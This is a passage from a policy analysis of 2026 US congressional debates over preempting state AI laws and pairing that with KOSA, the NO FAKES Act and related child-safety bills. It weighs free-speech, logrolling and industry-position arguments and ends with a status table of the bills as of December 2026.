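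EFF's position on preemption would keep SB 243 in place and leave its speech problems to the courts. The case for displacing it depends on what would replace it. If the GUARD Act replaced it, every user of a companion chatbot might have to prove their identity, as Loesel warns, whereas SB 243 applies its special rules for minors only when the operator knows the user is one. On free speech grounds alone, SB 243 is preferable to the GUARD Act. If Congress displaced SB 243 without replacing it, speech would be freer, but users would have to rely on suits like the one before Judge Conway.

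Colorado's AI Act of 2024 mainly required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, did not discriminate unlawfully. It never took full effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, the Justice Department joined the case, and Colorado agreed not to enforce the law while the case continued. In May the state replaced it with a narrower law based on notices, before any court had decided whether the original was constitutional. EPIC complained that the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

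Barthold and Cohn object to laws that hold an AI company liable for unequal outcomes even if it meant to treat everyone alike. Cohn expects developers to respond by making models hide uncomfortable facts, such as differences in crime rates between groups. That is a real danger for a general chatbot, but much less of one for software that scores job applicants, because employers use the scores to make decisions rather than to learn about the world. Such liability is also not new in hiring, where the Supreme Court has recognised claims over unequal outcomes since 1971.

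EFF's reasons for keeping state laws are therefore stronger for Colorado's original law than for SB 243. The free-market groups could still object to the law's cost, but the free speech argument for preempting its rules on hiring and lending is weak. Blackburn's package probably would not have affected the law, since none of the three bills deals with discrimination.

There is even less disagreement about fraud. If a swindler clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money, a state's ordinary fraud law already covers it, and Coleman names fraud laws as a proper way to deal with AI. Preemption by subject could still block a state law specifically against scams that use cloned voices, even though such a law restricts no protected speech. A defendant could argue that the law is preempted because it deals with digital replicas, the subject of the NO FAKES Act.

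### Preemption of laws that restrict speech

Preemption can also remove laws that free speech groups dislike. On 30 June 2025, three days after the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age verification law for pornography sites, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) warned that the Senate's compromise on the AI moratorium might undo the victory. NCOSE's *AI Moratorium Compromise Could Invalidate TX Age Verification Law Affirmed by SCOTUS* (2025) reasoned as follows:

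1. The compromise defined an AI system as any software or tool that operates "in whole or in part" using AI.
2. Texas lets sites use any commercially reasonable method to check ages, and some of those methods, such as estimating age from a face, use AI.
3. A site that chose such a method would bring the Texas law within the five-year pause on state AI regulation.

NCOSE campaigns for age verification, so it offered this argument as a reason to reject the moratorium. The argument is plausible but far from certain. The compromise exempted children's safety laws that did not place an undue or disproportionate burden on AI systems, and Texas could have replied that its law burdened AI very little because sites could check documents instead. But a pornography company would have had a strong incentive to make the argument, and a court might have taken years to decide it.

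A free speech group that wanted fewer age checks might have welcomed the result, but it would have been accidental, because the moratorium applied to laws that affected AI whether or not they restricted speech. The moratorium could also have blocked a state from punishing a company whose AI denied people loans because of their race.

According to Steptoe, the White House's March framework said states should not unduly burden people's use of AI for things that would be lawful without it. That is much closer to what a free speech group might want. Under that rule, a state that lets a comedian write a sketch about the governor by hand would have trouble punishing him for writing it with a chatbot, while fraud and discrimination would stay illegal either way. The description of the package from Blackburn's office did not suggest a test of that kind.

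## Objections to joining the bills in one trade

Most of what the free speech groups wrote in June was about KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age checks, and it would still apply if Congress passed each bill separately. An objection to the trade itself would have to matter even to someone who doesn't object to the individual bills.

One way to test whether an objection is to joining the bills or to KOSA itself is to replace KOSA with a harmless bill. Suppose the White House had offered to support a law requiring app stores to display a helpline number, and had still asked Congress to block some state AI laws in return. Most of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's argument would no longer apply, which suggests it is mainly an objection to KOSA. ITIF's argument would still apply.

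### Votes that a bill could not win alone

McGarry wrote in the Washington Examiner that legislators had introduced KOSA in three successive Congresses and that it was "too unpopular to pass alone". He thought Blackburn was joining it to preemption for that reason. He conceded that logrolling, the trading of votes on legislation, has gone on since the first Congress.

In a chamber of nine, for example, three members want bill A, three want bill B, and three want neither. On its own, each bill fails by three votes to six. If the supporters of A and B agree to back both, the combined bill passes by six to three.

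Whether this result is bad depends on how much the bills harm everyone else. Suppose each bill gives each of its supporters 4 points and takes 1 point from each of the other six members. Passing both produces a net gain of 12 points, which the chamber would have missed by voting on them separately. If the loss rises from 1 point to 3, the six dealmakers still gain 1 point each, so the combined bill still passes. But the three members outside the deal lose 6 points each, and the chamber as a whole is 12 points worse off.

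So the objection depends on a claim that the trade harms people outside it. McGarry makes such a claim, since he thinks this instance of logrolling "threatens to flatten the First Amendment itself". But that is his objection to KOSA. If the bill only required a helpline number, he would have little reason to object to the trade.

Supporters can fairly reply that bargaining across issues is ordinary lawmaking. The federal Constitution, unlike most state constitutions, does not limit a bill to one subject. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who voted for the KIDS Act despite his doubts, told Politico that members have to vote for imperfect things "all the time in this business".

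McGarry's premise about KOSA's unpopularity is also doubtful. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in 2024, and it then stalled in the House over First Amendment concerns, according to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*. Preemption did much worse. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium in 2025, negotiators also left preemption out of that year's defence bill, according to ARI's *AI law preemption dropped from NDAA*, a statement by an advocacy group that had campaigned against it. The 99 to 1 vote exaggerates the opposition to a narrower clause because it concerned a ten-year moratorium, but preemption still needed the other bill's supporters more than KOSA did.

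His argument is stronger for the House, where Speaker Mike Johnson had held up earlier versions. The White House might have persuaded Johnson to allow a vote on the duty of care, so Blackburn may have wanted the president's influence over House Republicans more than extra votes in the Senate.

A better objection to logrolling is that a single vote hides what legislators think of each part. A senator could vote for the package, take credit for KOSA, and tell angry state officials that she never wanted to block their laws. This objection holds even if every bill is harmless. But it applies equally to the KIDS Act, which combined 14 proposals, and to most large budget and defence bills, so it is a weak reason to reject a package outright. It is a good reason to allow separate votes on amendments.

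### A known price for an unknown return

Loesel argued that the trade would impose a "real and immediate cost" on online expression in exchange for "a narrow, still undefined preemption". R Street similarly warned of "Swiss cheese" preemption. Both want relief from state AI laws, so they questioned whether the White House was getting enough for what it offered.

A published text would have settled the "undefined" complaint, which is separate from the "narrow" one. Until then, the missing text was a good reason to withhold support, and some children's safety advocates did so, according to Mitchell. It was a weaker reason to tell the administration to walk away, since negotiators could still have improved the clause.

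The complaint about narrowness conflicts with the main argument for joining the issues, that a single national standard needs federal rules to replace the state ones. Sen. Marsha Blackburn made this argument before the talks began. In *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), her office quoted her promise of "one federal rulebook for AI" that would include KOSA and the NO FAKES Act. In a March statement quoted by PYMNTS, she contrasted federal standards with "AI amnesty", her term for blocking state laws without protecting anyone. A supporter quoted in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, also from her office, said her proposal could win "the broad coalition a national standard requires".

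This defence works for some pairings but not others. If Congress tells app stores how to check ages, it makes sense for the same bill to decide whether Texas can tell them something different. But federal rules on digital replicas don't replace a state's rules on what a chatbot must do when a child mentions suicide, so using the NO FAKES Act to win votes for blocking those rules would be an exchange of favours.

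The defence also supports part of Loesel's case. If preemption covers only what the new federal rules cover, companies swap state duties for federal ones. Uniform rules have some value to a company that would otherwise follow dozens of different rules on autoplay, but companies get no relief from state laws on hiring software or frontier models. Such a trade therefore offers very little to a group that mainly wants less regulation of AI.

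The free-market groups' concessions were less certain than Loesel suggested, however, because courts might block parts of the bills. Suppose a court struck down KOSA's duty of care after three years but left the preemption clause in force, as courts often do when the rest of a law can work without the invalid part. The free-market groups would keep preemption without the concession they most disliked, and parents would have neither the state protections nor the federal one. Congress could avoid this by making preemption end if a court struck down the matching federal rule.

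### Whether bundling damages debate

Johnson warned in a statement for ITIF that pairing the bills "could sabotage the ongoing debate surrounding each of these issues". Johnson did not explain how, but a dispute over one part could plausibly delay all the others. Negotiators could also refuse to correct a flaw because reopening the text might upset the bargain. For example, a senator who wanted the NO FAKES Act to protect platforms that reasonably mistake a video for lawful satire might hear that the deal was already closed.

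This objection applies even to good bills, because they too may need correcting. Blackburn's earlier draft shows why the concern was realistic. According to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026), the draft ran to nearly 300 pages in March, and most of the bills it incorporated had not, in that Congress, gone through a committee markup, the meeting where members debate and amend a text.

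Supporters of the trade could answer that KOSA had already been debated for years, and that a deal can force legislators to make a decision they would otherwise keep postponing. ITIF's alternative, passing preemption on its own, would also favor one side, because supporters of the other bills would lose their best bargaining chip and technology companies would have less reason to compromise later.

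Senate committees approved the NO FAKES Act in June and KOSA in August, so the talks did not stop work on the separate bills. This is only weak evidence against ITIF's objection, because the negotiators never published a combined bill that could have displaced the others.

The KIDS Act supports ITIF's argument better. House leaders released the compromise text on 22 June and held the vote a week later under a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, as The Nexus of Privacy explains. The procedure also bars floor amendments, so members who liked the video game provisions but feared age checks had to accept or reject the whole bill.

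### Meta's change of position

Meta helped derail KOSA in 2024 and kept opposing it after its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, according to Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026). By mid-June 2026, Meta had reportedly dropped its opposition as part of the deal. In Fight for the Future's *Meta Latest Big Tech Company to Back KOSA*, Greer treated this as proof that a bill meant to hold technology companies accountable would not do so. Greer expected KOSA to hurt smaller competitors and let the largest companies blame the government when they removed marginalised people's speech.

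The argument about the trade can be separated from Greer's view of KOSA:

1. KOSA is supposed to restrain companies such as Meta.
2. Meta fought the bill for at least two years.
3. It stopped when the White House proposed adding preemption and the App Store Accountability Act, both of which it wanted.
4. The package was therefore probably worth more to Meta than KOSA would cost it.

The conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that KOSA is weak. If the duty of care placed no burden on Meta, the company would have had little reason to fight it or want anything in return. Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, interpreted the change similarly, telling Axios that the company was "fine with a duty of care" if it got its "pound of flesh in return".

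Industry support is ambiguous evidence because a company may back a rule that is harmless, that its competitors will find harder to follow, or that is cheaper to comply with than many state rules. Microsoft, Snap and Pinterest supported KOSA before anyone reported a trade, so the promise of preemption in June cannot explain their position. Meta's case is more informative because the timing suggests why the company changed its position.

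Meta reportedly offered to drop its opposition to KOSA in exchange for protection from state-law claims about children's online safety. A Reuters report of 19 June, republished as Claims Journal's *Meta Lobbies Congress for Protection From Child-Harm Lawsuits* (2026), cited a source who said Meta had proposed draft language making online companies "immune from suit or liability under state law" for such claims. Meta faced thousands of these suits, and Julia Duncan of the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' group, said the language would end any still pending when the law took effect.

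Legislators had given no sign of accepting the language, and Blackburn's spokesperson said her office had not seen it and "would never consider it". The report is therefore good evidence of what Meta wanted but not of what the package contained. It also suggests that Meta's support was conditional, although Fight for the Future had described the change as complete two days earlier.

The White House was also discussing a smaller deal in the same period. According to a Politico report quoted by The Nexus of Privacy, it agreed to back a bill supported by Senator Chuck Grassley, the Judiciary Committee's chairman, if he let lower-ranking executives from Meta and Google testify at a children's safety hearing. Three people with knowledge of the discussions described this exchange. It helps explain why Senator Richard Blumenthal, KOSA's chief Democratic sponsor, told Axios that senators had to prevent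 an "alliance with big tech".

On 26 August, Meta settled with US states over claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram in ways that harmed children. It agreed to pay billions of dollars and change its products. A Meta official told reporters that "we didn't get there this Congress" on KOSA, but that the settlement would lead to "basically the same place".

If the official was right, the states obtained much of what KOSA would have required of Meta without giving up any of their laws. This is the best evidence that the trade would have required children's safety groups to give up too much, especially since the immunity Meta sought would probably have weakened the states' position. But the official had an obvious interest in making the settlement sound complete, and the settlement binds only Meta. As the official noted, Meta also gained a new reason to support a federal law, because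 a statute would impose similar rules on its competitors.

### Child safety groups and preemption

Axios reported on 24 June that the children's safety groups, which were supposed to benefit from the trade, were uncomfortable with blocking state laws. They saw preemption as a concession made to get KOSA, whereas Loesel and R Street saw KOSA as a concession made to get preemption.

Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Mitchell that the preemption wording would "make or break the deal". He said some White House officials still wanted the broadest possible version, and that his group would oppose any bill that would "preempt far more than what you protect". He thinks Congress should displace state law only where the same bill provides a federal protection.

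Cochrane's condition conflicts directly with what the free-market groups wanted. Loesel would have seen a clause narrow enough for Cochrane as too little in exchange for a large concession. R Street complained that the deal was unlikely to preempt state AI regulation comprehensively, but a clause that did so would have lost Cochrane's support. Better drafting could not have satisfied both sides, even if it had removed the uncertainty about the clause.

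Parents who had lost children also complained that the White House had not consulted them about the talks. One mother, whose child had died by suicide, told Mitchell this was "devastating." She wanted a strong federal bill that did not restrict what states could do.

Not all the groups rejected the deal. Mitchell's sources said they largely trusted Blackburn to protect children in the negotiations. In an interview with The Daily Signal about her earlier framework, Blackburn called the Senate version of KOSA and the GUARD Act her red lines. Including the GUARD Act would have pleased many of these groups, but its age checks would have made the package harder for free speech groups to accept.

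### The bills from June to December 2026

On 24 June, Axios described resistance to the trade from legislators, advocates and the administration. Within days, senior Democrats publicly rejected it. Blumenthal said preemption "should not be a part of it, period". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said there was no need to tie children's safety "to bad AI policy".

Their opposition mattered because Republicans held only 53 of the 60 votes they needed, and the White House had counted on children's safety measures to win over Democrats. But the Democrats leading the work on KOSA could demand the bill without accepting preemption in return. McGarry had not considered that combining the two bills might lose votes.

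The House vote of 267 to 117 on 29 June also suggests that weaker preemption attracts support. In March, the House committee had approved the earlier KIDS Act, with its stronger preemption clause, on a party-line vote. The June version, which softened that clause and left out AI preemption, won more than two-thirds of the votes cast. New privacy protections for minors also helped, but preemption clearly mattered to some members. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York voted against even the revised bill, and told Politico that the state attorneys general's warning about preemption had "weighed heavily" on her decision.

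The House vote did not resolve the dispute with the Senate. A week earlier, Blumenthal had called the revised bill "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Hagen (2026) reports in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own KOSA, with the duty of care, on 5 August. The bill was one of four children's safety proposals the committee advanced that day, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

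That vote is further evidence against the claim that KOSA needed preemption to succeed, though committee members sometimes approve a bill they expect to change later. On 30 September, Paul blocked KOSA and Cruz blocked the NO FAKES Act, which is weaker evidence for the claim. One senator can stop such a quick vote, so neither block shows that the bill lacked a majority.

The separate attempts also suggest that the bills were no longer joined in one package. In December 2025, Blackburn promised to introduce a combined bill in the new year. It was still a draft in March 2026, and on 17 June Mitchell wrote that Blackburn would "soon introduce" the version negotiated with the White House. Blackburn appears never to have done so. By late August, Axios was describing the deal as one that "would have preempted" state AI regulation.

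State legislatures meanwhile passed more laws that Congress could preempt. In September, California's governor signed 13 children's online safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One bars platforms from giving users under 16 access to autoplay and personalised feeds. Another requires companion chatbot companies to provide parental controls and undergo outside safety audits. These laws gave technology companies more to gain from a broad preemption clause and children's safety groups more to lose, so a later deal would probably be harder to reach.

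The annual defence bill offered another chance to combine the issues. Congress passes it every year, so legislators often try to attach stalled measures to it. In June, The Nexus of Privacy predicted that KOSA's supporters would try this again, as they had in 2022 and 2024. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

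In November, senators were discussing a different online safety measure. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill included a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin to let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp does not mention KOSA or AI preemption. So senators were still willing to combine unrelated issues, but they had chosen a proposal aimed at sexual abuse, which avoids much of the dispute over lawful speech.

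The table shows how far each part had got by early December 2026.

| Measure | Furthest step | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's combined bill | Draft in March, talks with the White House in June | Apparently never introduced |
| Senate KOSA | Unanimous committee approval on 5 August | Not law; Paul had blocked a quick Senate vote |
| KIDS Act | Passed by the House on 29 June | Not law; Senate sponsors of KOSA opposed it |
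| NO FAKES Act | Unanimous committee approval in June | Not law; Cruz had blocked a quick Senate vote |
| Preemption of state AI laws | Several drafts and an executive order | No federal statute |

EPIC was still campaigning against preemption in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. In that month's elections, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, beginning in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state AI laws to persist but acknowledges that the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

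Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January. Unless KOSA and the NO FAKES Act pass before then, their supporters will have to reintroduce them in a Senate run by the party whose leading negotiators refused to combine KOSA with preemption.
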